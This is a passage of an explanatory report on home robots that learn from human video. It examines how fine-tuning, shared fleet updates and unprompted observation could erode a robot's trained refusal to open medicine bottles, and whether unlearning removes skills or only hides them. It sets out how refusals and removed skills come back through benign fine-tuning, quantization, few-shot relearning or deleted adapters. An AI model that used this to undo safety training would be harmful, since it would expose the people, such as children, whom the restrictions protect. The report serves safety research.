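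Owners may soon be able to do this kind of training themselves. NVIDIA introduced the world-action model GR00T 2 at a robotics conference in November, along with other tools described in its announcement, *Practice Makes Precise* (Docca, 2026). According to *NVIDIA GR00T 2 transfère des compétences humaines aux robots* (Le Fil Robotique, 2026), the model averaged 40% success on 50 tasks that nobody had demonstrated on the robot used. After five demonstrations of each task and 30 minutes of fine-tuning on one consumer graphics card, it reached 95%. In another experiment, a five-fingered robot hand learned only from human demonstrations to line a laboratory funnel with filter paper and wet the paper, and it succeeded in 65% of trials.

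*英伟达的夏天，具身模型公司的冬天？* (易, 2026) reports that NVIDIA planned to release the model's weights and code in December. Once a developer publishes the weights, it can no longer require everyone who fine-tunes the model to repeat the safety tests.

### What an update does to a refusal

To break a restriction on a withheld skill, the robot only has to stop refusing. Suppose that in front of a medicine bottle it either draws back or opens the bottle, and let the strength of its refusal be

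m(θ) = log P(draws back | θ) − log P(opens | θ).

A small training step that reduces some loss L, with step size η, changes this to approximately

m(θ′) ≈ m(θ) − η ∇m(θ) · ∇L(θ).

The refusal weakens whenever the last product is positive, which means that the step that improves the new task also makes the robot less likely to draw back. This can happen even when the new task doesn't involve medicine. For example, training on stiff jam jars makes the robot more likely to reach for a lid and twist it, and the policy uses many of the same weights for jars and medicine bottles. Training on scenes in which the robot should draw back would have the opposite effect.

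A dangerous change can be too small for an ordinary test to detect. If the robot opens the bottle once in 1,000 chances, m is about 6.9. If training reduces m by 2.3, the risk rises to about 1%, but a tester who ran 100 trials would still have a 37% chance of seeing no failures. With one chance a day, the risk of at least one failure in a year would rise from about 31% to 97%.

The direct evidence that harmless training weakens refusals comes from language models. Qi and colleagues showed in 2023 that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions could make a chat model more willing to answer harmful requests. In *Benign Samples Matter!*, Guan, Hu and colleagues (2025) looked for the examples in harmless datasets that contributed most to this effect. They reported that fine-tuning on just 100 of these examples severely weakened safety training across seven language models. A developer who screened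 the data for dangerous content would have let all 100 through. The researchers chose the examples to do as much damage as possible, so an average set of 100 would presumably do less.

Fine-tuning may weaken refusals partly because they depend on very little of the model's output. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2025), Qi, Panda and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the first few words of a language model's answer. Fine-tuning also changed those words most, and limiting this change preserved more refusals. A robot that has learned to draw back from a medicine bottle may have a similar weakness. Once its gripper is on the cap, its view resembles the start of many jar-opening tasks, and its training may include no examples of stopping at that point.

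For vision-language-action and world-action models, the evidence is less direct because it concerns skills. In *WAM-TTT*, the researchers trained one version of their model further on the paired human data without using fast weights. Its average progress in the laboratory was 29.8%, down from 50.2% for the original model. Progress on passing a bottle from one hand to the other fell from 72.0% to 11.6%, while progress on swapping two objects rose from 66.7% to 74.1%. The policies that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned for comparison with HOST also lost more than half of their success on old tasks. These results show that further training can damage behaviour that nobody meant to change, but neither these experiments nor those on TIDE and RoboTTT measured whether a robot still declined a task.

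The damage could also help the developer. If training on towels made the robot worse at pressing and twisting, it would be less able to open the medicine bottle, even if its refusal to do so were weaker. Training on jars is more worrying because it would preserve the movements needed to open the bottle.

Keeping most of the weights frozen is only a partial defence. *WAM-TTT* argues that a film used at deployment can change the memory but "cannot rewrite the policy itself". This is true of the slow weights, but the robot's movements, including those it makes to refuse a task, depend on both the slow weights and the memory. If the robot draws back because its video half predicts an arm moving away, a film of someone opening the bottle would push that prediction towards the cap. The size of the update is not a reliable guide to its effect either, as GEN-1.5's ten gradient steps showed.

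### The bottle in one home

Suppose the developer of the home robot has trained it to draw back from medicine bottles and then uses a system like TIDE to improve it in the home. The robot stops in front of a bottle of vitamins, which looks like medicine. The resident takes control, opens the bottle and hands control back. TIDE would label her movements as human, train the policy to reproduce them, and have the robot act as a person would when it works alone. Although she only wanted her vitamins, she would also be training the robot to open childproof caps.

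TIDE makes this worse by keeping only episodes that a person has confirmed as successful. If the resident asks for a tablet and the robot correctly refuses, nobody will mark the task as complete, so the system discards the episode. After a month, the new data might contain many examples of the robot opening lids and none of it refusing. This filter was sensible in Gu and colleagues' experiments, because a robot that didn't fold a towel had failed at the task rather than correctly refused it.

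The developer could count a correct refusal as a success and include scenes of refusal in the original data, which supply one-sixth of the training examples. Qi and colleagues found in 2023 that mixing safety examples into a language model's new data helped but did not fully restore the original refusals, so the developer should still test each version before it reaches the robot and keep the approved version as a fallback.

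With WAM-TTT, the resident would have to choose a film for the robot to learn from. The developer could limit the damage by resetting the fast weights after each task, though the robot would then need the film again the next day. RoboTTT resets itself, so a weakened refusal should recover at the next attempt, but the robot could still open the bottle during the current one.

### The bottle in 500 homes

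Robots could also learn from one another. Huang and colleagues treat robots sharing knowledge as a research goal, and Gu and colleagues cite *Learning while Deploying*, a 2026 paper on reinforcement learning across a fleet. A developer could collect data from every home, train one policy on all of it and send that policy back to the robots.

Suppose there are 500 robots, each in a different home, and each home has a 1% chance per year of producing data that would make a robot lose the refusal. If each robot learns only from its own home, about five will lose it in a year. If the robots share all their updates, and data from one home is enough to remove the refusal from every robot, the chance that all 500 lose it within a year is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99%.

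In practice, combining the data would dilute an unusual lesson. Suppose the developer averages the changes from N homes, and write the change from home i as μ + δᵢ, where μ is common to all homes and δᵢ is particular to that one. The average is

μ + (1/N) Σ δᵢ.

If the homes are independent, the second term typically shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so with 500 homes it would be about 22 times smaller than in a single home. But μ does not shrink, so although one resident's vitamins would hardly matter, the jars that people open in every kitchen would still push all the robots the same way. Averaging therefore gives little protection against erosion by ordinary, harmless data. Balancing human and robot actions across the fleet, as TIDE does within a session, could also undo some of the dilution, because the few homes where people often take control would supply much of the training data.

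The right behavior can also differ between homes. The developer might sell the same robot to people with arthritis, for whom opening medicine bottles is one of its main uses. A shared update trained on their data could teach robots in homes with small children to open the bottles too. The policy would need a reliable way to tell which rule applied, but a kitchen counter with a bottle on it may look the same in both kinds of home. The developer could train a separate policy for each group, but each would then have less training data.

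Sharing updates also has a safety advantage. A developer that releases one version to the whole fleet can test it thoroughly, send it to a few homes first and withdraw it everywhere if a robot opens a bottle. If 500 robots each train themselves, the developer has 500 different policies to test, and a failure in one home reveals little about the other robots.

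## Watching without being asked to learn

In nearly all the experiments so far, a person picked a clip, gave it to the robot and asked it to do the task shown. The woman taking her pill in the kitchen is an example of unprompted observation, in which a robot takes in footage that nobody chose as a lesson, of a task that nobody has asked it to do. The household robot that Chen and colleagues imagine would have to learn this way.

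Before her routine could affect what the robot does, the robot would have to pick out the episode with the bottle from a continuous stream of video, infer what she was trying to do, and keep a record of it. Later, while carrying out another request, it would have to find that record and use it. Researchers have built versions of each step, but rarely in the same robot.

### From a day's footage to a stored episode

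*R+X* (Papagiannis, Di Palo and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot arm that works from unlabelled video, which a person recorded with a chest-mounted camera while doing everyday tasks in many rooms. When a user gives the robot a command, a vision-language model searches the recording for every clip that shows the task. Other software extracts the path of the person's hand from each clip, and a language model uses these paths as examples to work out a path for the gripper. The robot succeeded in 70% of trials across 12 tasks, including wiping and turning on a light. However, the search for clips starts only after a command arrives, and the command specifies which task to look for.

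*MoCaP* (Cai, Kamijo and colleagues, 2026) cuts up footage before anyone has requested anything. The footage came from camera glasses that a person wore indoors. The software looks for stretches where the picture barely moves, as happens when someone stops walking to handle an object. GPT-5.6, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, then identifies the object, the hand, the last frame before the person reaches and the first frame of contact. If the woman wore such glasses, the software would probably record each morning that a hand had touched a medicine bottle.

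Recognising what the hand was doing is harder. *Monkey See, Can Monkey Do?* (Gu, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of giving a policy this information in ten simulated tabletop tasks. In one, a vision-language model watched the human video and wrote an instruction. In the other, the policy received frames of the video directly. The policy opened a lid in 93% of trials with the frames and 20% with the written instruction. With clutter that had been absent in training, the rates fell to 62% and 7%. The frames worked better, but a developer could check written instructions much more easily than a policy's use of frames. On tasks with several steps, such as emptying a basket, no policy that received video succeeded in more than 25% of trials, even though the policies had trained on robot recordings of the same tasks.

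What the robot can do later depends on what the system keeps. R+X keeps all the footage in which hands are visible, which would include the path of the woman's hand as she opened the bottle. MoCaP keeps a written description of the rooms and objects, up to 32 frames to illustrate it, and three frames for each time the person handled something. It would retain where the bottle stands and where the woman stood when she reached for it, but hardly anything about how she opened it.

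### Using the episode for another request

Cai and colleagues tested their stored footage on a wheeled robot with two arms. The robot picked up a cardboard box in 16 of 20 trials, and a can it could not see from its starting point in 8 of 10. The footage helped it find things and approach them from a workable side. With the footage, the robot reached a bin in another room in all ten trials, compared with seven without it. From one awkward starting point, the robot got into position to grasp the object in 14 of 15 trials when it knew where the person had stood, and in none when it did not. The grasps came from a separate planner, so the robot learned no new way of handling objects. The researchers tested it in only one environment, with one recording.

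A request does not have to name the task in the footage. When Papagiannis and colleagues told their robot to "make the room less dark", the vision-language model found clips of the person turning on a light. "Bring the tablets" might lead to the pill routine in the same way, even though it doesn't mention the bottle or the cap.

*Recursive Video In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot* describes an agent that also chooses which part of a video to consult, and when. GPT-6 Astra controls a simulated robot by calling tools, one of which is a trained policy for grasping. Software divides the demonstration video at each grasp, each release and each movement of a door or drawer. Astra receives an outline of the video before it plans, and can request a short clip of any part while the robot is working. It requested clips in 97% of 400 episodes. In a sample of 100 requests, 68 came after a step had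 gone wrong. In one episode, the gripper closed on top of a moka pot. Astra requested the clip of that step, which showed the demonstrator holding the pot by its handle, and then had the robot do the same.

These clips raised success on a benchmark with altered layouts and instructions from 92.6% to 96.5%. In the hardest group of long tasks, Astra succeeded in 84% of episodes when it could request clips, 72% with no video and 66% when it received the whole video at once. The researchers supplied the demonstration, which showed a human-controlled robot, not a person. If the goal had changed, they also told Astra which parts no longer applied. Repeated viewing could not make up for what the robot was unable to do. Astra viewed an average of 21.2 clips in failed episodes and 4.3 in successful ones. The researchers logged every request, and a developer who did the same could see whether the agent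 had consulted the pill routine before the robot touched the bottle.

### How close robots are to the whole chain

No published robot completes the whole process, from watching people to learning skills from them, unattended. MoCaP comes closest, because its software cuts, labels and stores footage before any request and then uses it for several tasks. But a person wore the camera, and the robot learned about places and positions, which would not help it open a bottle. R+X learns how to handle objects, but it doesn't look for a relevant episode in its footage until it has a command. HOST can follow a human video and store it for later, but somebody has to supply the video.

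The first three steps might not need to be very reliable. Suppose a robot has only a 10% chance each morning of isolating the pill routine, interpreting it correctly and storing it. If the mornings are independent, its chance of having at least one good record after 30 days is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96%. They won't be fully independent, since a camera that cannot see the counter will miss the bottle every day. But a resident repeats her routine far more often than a researcher repeats a demonstration, so error rates that would spoil a one-shot experiment may only delay learning in a home.

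### Learning from people at play

Before selling a robot, developers can also train it on unscripted footage. In *MimicDroid*, Shah, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a policy for a humanoid robot using only videos of human play, in which a person handles objects out of curiosity, with no set task. The person might open an oven, put bread on the tray and later move the bread somewhere else.

To turn this into training data, the software picks a random stretch of video and looks for others that resemble it. It describes a stretch σ of T frames as

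φ(σ) = [ (1/T) Σ g(sₜ), a₁, …, a_T ],

where g(sₜ) summarises the appearance of frame t, and aₜ is the movement of the hand at that moment, which another model estimates from the video. Two stretches count as similar if these lists of numbers point in nearly the same direction. The policy then learns to predict the hand movements in one stretch from the similar ones. If the person moves some bread from a plate to the oven and later does the same with a bagel, the first can serve as a demonstration for the second, although the person was not trying to teach anything.

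At test time, someone still had to give the robot one to three videos of the task. The real robot succeeded in 53% of trials with familiar objects in a familiar setting, 23% with new objects, and 8% when the setting was new as well. Its most common error was doing the wrong task (26%), followed by missed grasps (16%). It also struggled with new movements, such as moving a tap handle upward when it had learned to move handles from left to right.

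*Learning Transferable World-Action Models from Task-Paired Human Videos* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) pairs human videos on a much larger scale. Its method, WATCH, matches first-person recordings of people doing compatible tasks with similar movements, producing about 11 million pairs of three-second clips. The model receives the video and movements from one clip and has to predict how the other continues from its first frame. The researchers then trained the model further on robot data. On MimicDroid's simulated benchmark, WATCH raised success from 40.9% to 68.3% for one world-action model and from 59.8% to 77.7% for another.

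A robot trained with WATCH does not learn from residents while it works. Unlike MimicDroid, WATCH needs task labels to find its pairs. Both methods improve a robot's general ability to follow a demonstration, so a developer who left medicine bottles out of the footage would still make the robot better at learning from a video of one.

### Agents that learned to follow others

Some years before these robots, simulated agents learned from others without anyone choosing what they should learn. Ndousse and colleagues (2021), in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, placed learning agents in a grid world with experts that already knew the order in which to visit a set of goals. The learners were rewarded only for their own progress, and in most circumstances did not learn from the experts. When the researchers also trained them to predict what they would observe next,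 the learners began to use the experts' movements as cues, even in new environments.

*Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission* (Bhoopchand and colleagues at DeepMind, 2023) trained agents on a similar task in a three-dimensional world. An expert was present only part of the time, so agents did better if they remembered the expert's route. After training, they could follow a human player through an unfamiliar world and repeat the route once the player had gone. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* (Cook and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea over several generations of agents, each learning partly from the previous one and partly alone. These agents outperformed others that had the same total experience in a single lifetime.

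All these agents could already move. They learned where to go and in what order, which is closer to what MoCaP extracts from its footage than to learning how to open a bottle. But they followed others because doing so earned them rewards, and no one chose what they should copy. A developer who uses rewards to train a robot around people might unintentionally produce the same tendency.

### How strongly a demonstration steers a robot

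*JEDI* reports a test of how much a policy relies on its demonstration, in which the researchers swap the demonstrated goal. Several simulated tasks share one scene, and each test has a default goal. The researchers gave the policy no instruction and one demonstration of a different goal, and measured

context-following rate = (attempts that reach the demonstrated goal) / (all attempts).

Over 1,200 attempts, JEDI's rate was 74.9%. A comparison model reached 34.1%, which is 40.8 points lower.

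The two models have the same design and differ only in their training objective. Both compress each demonstration into eight short lists of numbers, which the policy receives as context. The comparison model learns what to put in these lists only from errors in the robot's actions. JEDI also learns to use them to predict what the robot's camera will show at the next key moment, such as a grasp. Let e(C) be the error of this prediction with the right demonstrations, C, and let e(C′) be the error with demonstrations of another task, or of the same task done differently. Training adds the penalty

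max(0, m + e(C) − e(C′)),

which falls to zero only if the wrong demonstrations make the prediction worse by at least the margin m. A model that ignores its demonstrations makes the same error with both, so it always incurs a penalty of m.

The researchers warn that a policy that follows demonstrations will also follow wrong or harmful ones. They recommend restricting who can add demonstrations, because a higher context-following rate gives demonstrations more control over the robot.

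Ordinary tests can miss this difference. The researchers withheld the instruction from half of JEDI's training examples. With eight demonstrations, a version that always received the instruction succeeded in 78.2% of attempts, compared with JEDI's 80.2%, but its context-following rate was only 45.1%. Two robots could therefore perform about equally well in a product test but differ greatly in how easily a stray video would redirect them.

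A robot that collected its own footage would also store a lot that was irrelevant to a given request. JEDI handles this fairly well. Its success fell only from 80.2% to 76.1% when the researchers added 16 irrelevant demonstrations to eight relevant ones. When choosing demonstrations from a larger collection, JEDI favours those that best predict what happens in the others, assuming that most of the collection shows the intended task. In a home, this could favour whatever the residents do most often, such as opening the bottle, which the woman does every morning.

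### What "bring the tablets" leaves open

A robot can follow a demonstration by copying the movement or by pursuing the outcome. If it copies the movement, it presses and twists the cap because the woman did. If it pursues the outcome, it infers what she wanted to achieve and uses whatever movements will achieve it.

Policies trained on video mostly seem to copy. Shah and colleagues write that MimicDroid learns "how but not why motions matter", and so cannot transfer what it learns to a task with the same purpose but different movements. In another of JEDI's tests, the robot had to put two objects into a container, and either order gave the same result. It still followed the demonstrated order in 84.1% of attempts, while the comparison model did so in 52.2%. In Shah and colleagues' simulated tests, a method that received only a picture of the finished scene succeeded in at most 5% of trials.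 Agents built on general-purpose models are closer to pursuing an outcome. Astra copied its grip on the moka pot from a clip but planned the rest of the task around the goal.

Suppose somebody asks the home robot only to "bring the tablets". It could bring the closed bottle. But its record of the pill routine includes opening the bottle, and JEDI's policy tended to follow the demonstrations on anything the instruction didn't specify. A robot like this might open the bottle without being asked.

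A more explicit request would probably help. When the instruction and the demonstrations gave opposite orders, JEDI completed the task in the instructed order in 78.8% of attempts, versus 45.0% for the comparison model. Saying "Bring the tablets and leave the bottle closed" should therefore be safer, but few people would think to say it.

A tester could distinguish copying from pursuing the outcome by letting the robot watch the pill routine and then changing the scene. Nobody appears to have run this test on a robot, but the two should behave differently:

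| Scene when somebody says "bring the tablets" | Robot that copies the movement | Robot that pursues the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The closed bottle is on the counter | Opens it and shakes out a tablet | Brings the closed bottle, or opens it if it has inferred that the person wants a loose tablet |
| A loose tablet lies in a dish beside the closed bottle | Opens the bottle anyway | Brings the dish |
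| The bottle has a squeeze-and-turn cap | Presses and twists without success | Brings the closed bottle, or looks for another way to open it |
| The bottle is already open | Goes through the motions of opening it | Skips that step |

Neither kind of robot is safer in every scene. The robot that copies opens a bottle even when it has no need to, but it may fail if the cap is different. The robot that pursues the outcome may have no reason to open the bottle, but if it infers that the woman wants a loose tablet, blocking one movement may only lead it to try another.

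The tester would also have to watch the whole attempt. The woman closes the bottle after taking her pill, so a robot that copied her entire routine would close it too, and a tester who checked the bottle only at the end would miss that the robot had opened it.

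## Removing a skill from a robot's weights

A robot that didn't know how to open a medicine bottle would leave it closed in all of those scenes, whether it copied the woman or pursued her goal. The developer might therefore try to remove the skill from the weights before selling the robot. Researchers have begun to publish unlearning methods for robots, but "removed" can mean several things.

A developer who has used unlearning to remove a skill might claim that the behaviour is gone, meaning that the model fails whenever testers ask it to open the bottle. Another possible claim is that the information is gone, meaning that nobody can tell the model from one retrained from the start without any recordings of the skill. The developer might also claim that the skill is hard to train back in. This claim requires the unlearned model to need at least as much further training as the retrained one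 before it opens bottles reliably, and preferably much more.

A model can satisfy one of these claims and fail another. A small change might stop the robot from starting the movement but leave everything else it learned about bottles in place, so a little training would bring the skill back. Even R, which contains no trace of the deleted recordings, might learn to open the bottle quickly because it can already open jam jars.

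### How VLA-Forget edits a policy

*VLA-Forget* (Ranjan and Polyzou, 2026) describes an unlearning method for vision-language-action models, tested mainly on OpenVLA-7B, an open model with seven billion parameters. In OpenVLA, a vision encoder processes the camera image, a projector converts the result into a form the language model can use, and the language model outputs the movement as a series of codes. An unwanted behaviour may depend on all three parts.

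The developer first sorts recordings into three sets. For the home robot, the forget set would show medicine bottles being opened, and the retain set would show the robot's other tasks. The boundary set contains the retained examples that most resemble the forbidden ones in their objects, layout or wording, so it would mostly show jam jars.

The method then chooses which layers to change. For each layer l of the vision encoder and projector, it computes the gradient g_f of the error on the forget set and the gradient g_r of the error on the retain set. Apart from a small constant that prevents division by zero, the layer's score is

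φ(l) = (‖g_f‖ / ‖θ_l‖) × (1 − cos(g_f, g_r))^α,

where θ_l stands for the layer's weights and α sets how much the second factor counts. A layer scores highly if it matters a lot to the forbidden behaviour and if changing that behaviour pulls its weights in a different direction from the other tasks. For the upper layers of the language model, the score is simply ‖g_f‖ / ‖g_r‖.

These scores would probably steer the method away from the weights that control twisting, because the bottle and jar examples would push those weights in the same direction. The method would be more likely to change how the robot recognises a medicine bottle. The robot might then stop opening bottles that look like the ones in the forget set but still be able to make the twisting movement.

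Training minimises the combined loss

L_retain + λ₁ L_features − λ₂ L_forget − λ₃ L_mismatch,

where the λs set how much each term counts. L_retain measures errors on the retained tasks and any drift from the original model's answers. L_features measures changes in how the model represents images from the retain and boundary sets. The minus signs mean that training increases the other two terms: L_forget, the error in reproducing the forbidden actions, and L_mismatch, the distance between the new and original answers on the forget set. When the gradients of two objectives conflict, the method removes the part of one that works against the other.

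The editing has three stages. The vision stage weakens the robot's response to the sight that triggers the behaviour. The projector stage breaks the link between that sight and the instruction. The last stage changes upper layers of the language model, which choose the action. If the robot still retains too much of the behaviour, the method edits another of these layers and continues.

All the changes go into adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, while the original weights stay frozen. This lets a developer easily undo a bad edit by deleting the adapters. But anyone else who can delete them can also restore the removed skill, unless the developer merges the adapters into the model before shipping it.

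### What the scores show

Ranjan and Polyzou compared their method with gradient ascent, which simply trains the model to make larger errors on the forget set, and with negative preference optimisation (NPO), a gentler method that treats the forbidden actions as answers to avoid. These are the results for OpenVLA-7B on recordings from Open X-Embodiment, a large collection of robot data:

| Measure | What it records | Gradient ascent | NPO | VLA-Forget |
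|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forget score (higher is better) | Error in reproducing the forbidden actions | 93 | 90 | 93 |
| Forget accuracy drop (higher is better) | Loss of accuracy on the forbidden actions | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Retain score (higher is better) | Ability to reproduce the actions of other tasks | 60 | 88 | 91 |
| Retain accuracy drop (lower is better) | Loss of accuracy on other tasks | 0.45 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
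| Task success (higher is better) | Share of attempts that complete the task | 40% | 74% | 78% |
| Safety violations (lower is better) | Share of probing attempts with unsafe or forbidden behaviour | 5% | 8% | 5% |

Gradient ascent removed about as much of the targeted skill as VLA-Forget but harmed performance on the other tasks far more. Even with VLA-Forget, accuracy on those tasks fell by 0.21. The comparison doesn't include the unedited model's success rate, so it is unclear how many fewer tasks the edited model completed.

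The forget measures compare the model's actions with recorded ones, so a robot that opened the bottle with a different movement could still score well. The violation rate is a more relevant measure for a restriction, and 5% is high for a robot that sees the bottle every day. Not every violation would open a bottle, because the rate also counts cases where the robot only moves towards the wrong object.

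The forbidden behaviour also partly returned when the researchers quantized the models, which means rounding the weights to save memory. If the allowed values are Δ apart and the edit moved a weight by a smaller amount δ, the chance that the edit changes the rounded weight is roughly |δ|/Δ, so rounding erases most changes that are much smaller than Δ. With four bits per weight, violations rose from 5% to 8% for VLA-Forget, from 8% to 13% for NPO and from 5% to 16% for gradient ascent. Because VLA-Forget and gradient ascent had the same violation rate before rounding, a developer should test the version that will run on the robot.

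Ranjan and Polyzou say that their method does not formally guarantee erasure. They did not test whether further training would bring the behaviour back. Their evidence concerns only behaviour, and they leave open whether the method removes the underlying knowledge or mainly suppresses its expression.

### Traces of deleted demonstrations

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Demonstration Unlearning in Imitation Learning for Robotics*, tested both behaviour and information on real robots. They were concerned with people who withdraw consent for the use of their demonstrations. A robot arm learned to put a cup in place from 130 demonstrations, 30 of which taught it to let go in the wrong spot. It succeeded in 5 of 20 trials. A policy retrained without the 30 bad demonstrations succeeded in all 20. When the researchers instead edited the original policy to steer it towards the correct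 actions where the good and bad demonstrations diverged, it succeeded in 18.

A test for remaining information compared the policy's errors on the deleted demonstrations with its errors on similar ones it had never seen. The score is the probability that a randomly chosen deleted demonstration produces lower errors than a randomly chosen unseen one. The edited policy scored 1.000, the same as before the edit, while retrained policies averaged 0.639. The edit covered only a stretch that made up 8.6% of the frames, and the policy still retained information about much of the rest.

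Gradient ascent could lower this score to the level of the retrained policies. But in one case, the policy's error on the deleted demonstrations was 1.83 times that of a policy that had never seen them, which is a sign of tampering. The gradient-ascent policy the researchers ran on the robot succeeded in only 7 of 20 trials. When they combined the measures of behaviour and information, none of the edited policies they tested matched a group of 19 retrained ones.

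This kind of trace matters less for the medicine bottle than for privacy. A robot might remember what the woman's kitchen looked like without being able to open her bottle. A retrained policy, which passes the information test by definition, might still be able to open a bottle.

### Removing a fault instead of a skill

In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) used unlearning to remove a fault they call state hallucination, in which a robot acts as though it had achieved something it hasn't. For example, it closes its gripper on empty air, moves the empty gripper to the plate and opens it.

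Their method uses a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a policy's internal activity as a short list of active features. In this case, up to 100 of 4,096 features could be active for each patch of the image. For each feature and each region of the scene, such as the gripper, the researchers recorded the peak activity during an attempt and averaged it over attempts with the same outcome. They then computed

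s = m_H − ½(m_S + m_N),

where m_H is the average for failures with hallucination, m_S for clean successes and m_N for other failures. Using this score and two related comparisons, they chose five feature-region pairs to suppress. They also chose five associated with success to strengthen, and trained the policy to do both.

In simulation, hallucination fell from 70% to 44% of attempts for OpenVLA, and task success rose from 26% to 58%. For π0.5, a successor to π0, hallucination fell from 40% to 23% and success rose from 42% to 54%. Gradient ascent made hallucination more common in both models and nearly eliminated success. Across 50 attempts on a real arm, the new method raised the clean success rate by an average of 20 percentage points. The edited policies also kept an average of 89% of the behaviour that had been correct before.

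Removing a fault is probably easier than removing a skill. A robot that stops grasping empty air gets better at its other tasks. Opening a medicine bottle, however, is a skill that probably activates many of the same features as opening a jar, so removing it could make the robot worse at opening jars. The edit clearly made the robots more useful, but the remaining hallucination rates would be far too high for a safety restriction. Lee and colleagues do not report testing whether further training brings the fault back.

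### How quickly a removed skill returns

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Suppression Sticks, Locality Is Fragile*, did run such a test, on a simulated robot. They started with a policy that could do ten tasks. To remove one, they trained a separate copy of a base model on that task alone and subtracted what it had learned:

θ_edited = θ_policy − α(θ_expert − θ_base),

where α sets the strength of the edit. Once the expert model exists, the subtraction takes less than a second.

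After researchers removed the skill of opening a cabinet's middle drawer from a robot's policy, the policy failed all 20 attempts at the task. It also failed with three reworded instructions that had worked with the original policy. When the researchers retrained the edited policy on the drawer task for 250 steps, it succeeded in 17 of 20 attempts. The base model, which had never learned the task, failed all 20 after the same training.

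This suggests that the edit had hidden much of the skill without erasing it. The policy's internal activity on the drawer task also remained similar to the original's, averaging 0.89 on a scale where 1 means essentially the same. But the comparison may exaggerate how much of the skill survived. The base model had apparently not learned the other nine tasks either, so some of the edited policy's head start could have come from its earlier training with the same scene and robot. A fairer comparison would start from a policy trained on the other nine tasks, which Wang and colleagues had built for another experiment. They tested relearning on only one skill, with one training run.

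The base model had caught up by 500 steps, succeeding in all 20 attempts. Even starting with no knowledge of the task therefore delayed learning by only a few hundred steps.

Image generators can relearn an erased concept from just a few examples. In *Memory Self-Regeneration*, Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues (2025) used a few pictures to try to restore concepts that other researchers had erased from generators. Their software works out what noise each picture could have started from, blends the results to make more training examples, and trains a small adapter, which takes about 15 minutes.

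They measured recovery as

(rate after retraining − rate after erasure) / (original rate − rate after erasure).

One erasure method, ESD, reduced the rate at which test prompts produced nudity to 20% of the original model's rate. Retraining with three pairs of pictures raised it to 68% of the original rate, reversing 60% of the reduction. Training on pictures of men also restored nudity in pictures of women, which suggests that retraining restored the concept and didn't just teach the model to copy the examples.

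Some methods resisted recovery much better. One allowed no recovery of nudity but badly damaged the generator's other pictures. AdvUnlearn, which trains the model against prompts designed to bring the concept back, allowed 18% recovery and kept picture quality fairly close to the original. For parachutes, recovery was 4% with AdvUnlearn and 81% with ESD. Polowczyk and colleagues suggest that the weaker methods only cut the link between a word and a concept that remains intact, while the stronger ones replace the concept.

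A tester could do the same with the home robot by training it on three clips of one brand of push-and-twist bottle and then testing it on other brands. If the robot opened 90% of bottles originally, 5% after unlearning and 60% after the clips, it would have regained 55 of the 85 percentage points it lost, or about 65%. The tester should also train a robot that never learned the skill on the same clips, to find out how much of the recovery was new learning.

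### Making the skill hard to learn

A developer can also try to suppress a skill during a model's initial training. Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, did this with medical knowledge in language models of up to about one billion parameters. Earlier research on language models, such as *Deep Ignorance*, had found that filtering the training data withstands fine-tuning better than unlearning applied afterwards. Glarou and Jaggi tested whether they could improve on filtering.

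They used a classifier to rank web documents by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones, which made up 20% of the text. They trained the model on the rest. After every 50 ordinary steps, they added one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. In simplified form, the two kinds of step are

θ ← θ − η∇L_kept and θ ← θ + cη∇L_medical,

where η is the usual step size and c makes the second kind of step larger, by a factor of three in the biggest model. Ordinary training can repair accidental damage to other knowledge, but it has little medical text from which to rebuild what the ascent steps suppress.

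The researchers then fine-tuned each model on medical papers and counted how many tokens (pieces of text, usually a word or part of one) it needed to predict such papers as well as a model trained on the unfiltered data. At about one billion parameters, the filtered model needed 0.10 million tokens. Applying a standard unlearning method to the filtered model after training raised this to 0.15 million. DETER raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times as many as filtering alone. DETER's advantage over filtering alone grew with model size, starting at three times as many tokens in the smallest model.

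The 2.09 million tokens are a small amount of text, perhaps 15 to 20 books, and equal 0.010% of the model's original training text. Fine-tuning undid every method by this measure, although the DETER models still did worse on medical questions than the filtered models after further training. The experiments used medicine as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, so the results may not hold for other subjects or for much larger models.

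A robot version would add occasional training steps that make the policy worse at recorded bottle openings. Researchers would then count how many demonstrations the robot needs before it opens bottles as often as a robot trained on all the data. They would have to measure success on real attempts, because a small prediction error can ruin a movement while a larger one may have no effect.

It is uncertain whether DETER's advantage would carry over. Medical knowledge consists of many facts, while opening a childproof cap is one short movement, much like opening a jar. If a robot trained on filtered data needed five demonstrations, the number NVIDIA used to bring GR00T 2 to 95% on new tasks, a twentyfold increase would raise that to 100. If watching the woman taught the robot as much as those demonstrations, her morning routine would provide enough in a little over three months. This estimate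 also assumes that the robot must relearn the skill through changes to its weights, but a demonstration in its context might be enough.

### What the jam jars would cost

The simplest way to keep the robot from opening medicine bottles would be to remove the motion primitive for twisting lids. But the robot would then be unable to open jam jars, and probably sauce bottles and toothpaste tubes, so its owner would have good reason to teach it to twist lids again.

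Wang and colleagues measured how far this kind of damage spreads. In one group of simulated tasks, the robot had to put various objects in a basket, so every task used the same pick-and-place movement. They subtracted four tasks from the robot's weights, one at a time. Three of the four targeted skills fell to 10% success or less, but success on the other tasks also fell, from at least 95% to an average of 5.8%.

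In a more varied group of ten tasks, the subtraction worked selectively for five. When the researchers tested these five edits from new starting positions, the target skill failed every time, but the policies kept an average of only 52% of their success on the other tasks, ranging from 78% for one edit to 4% for another. Removing two skills at once left the others at 10%, and removing three left them at zero, so a developer could not simply subtract a whole list of forbidden skills.

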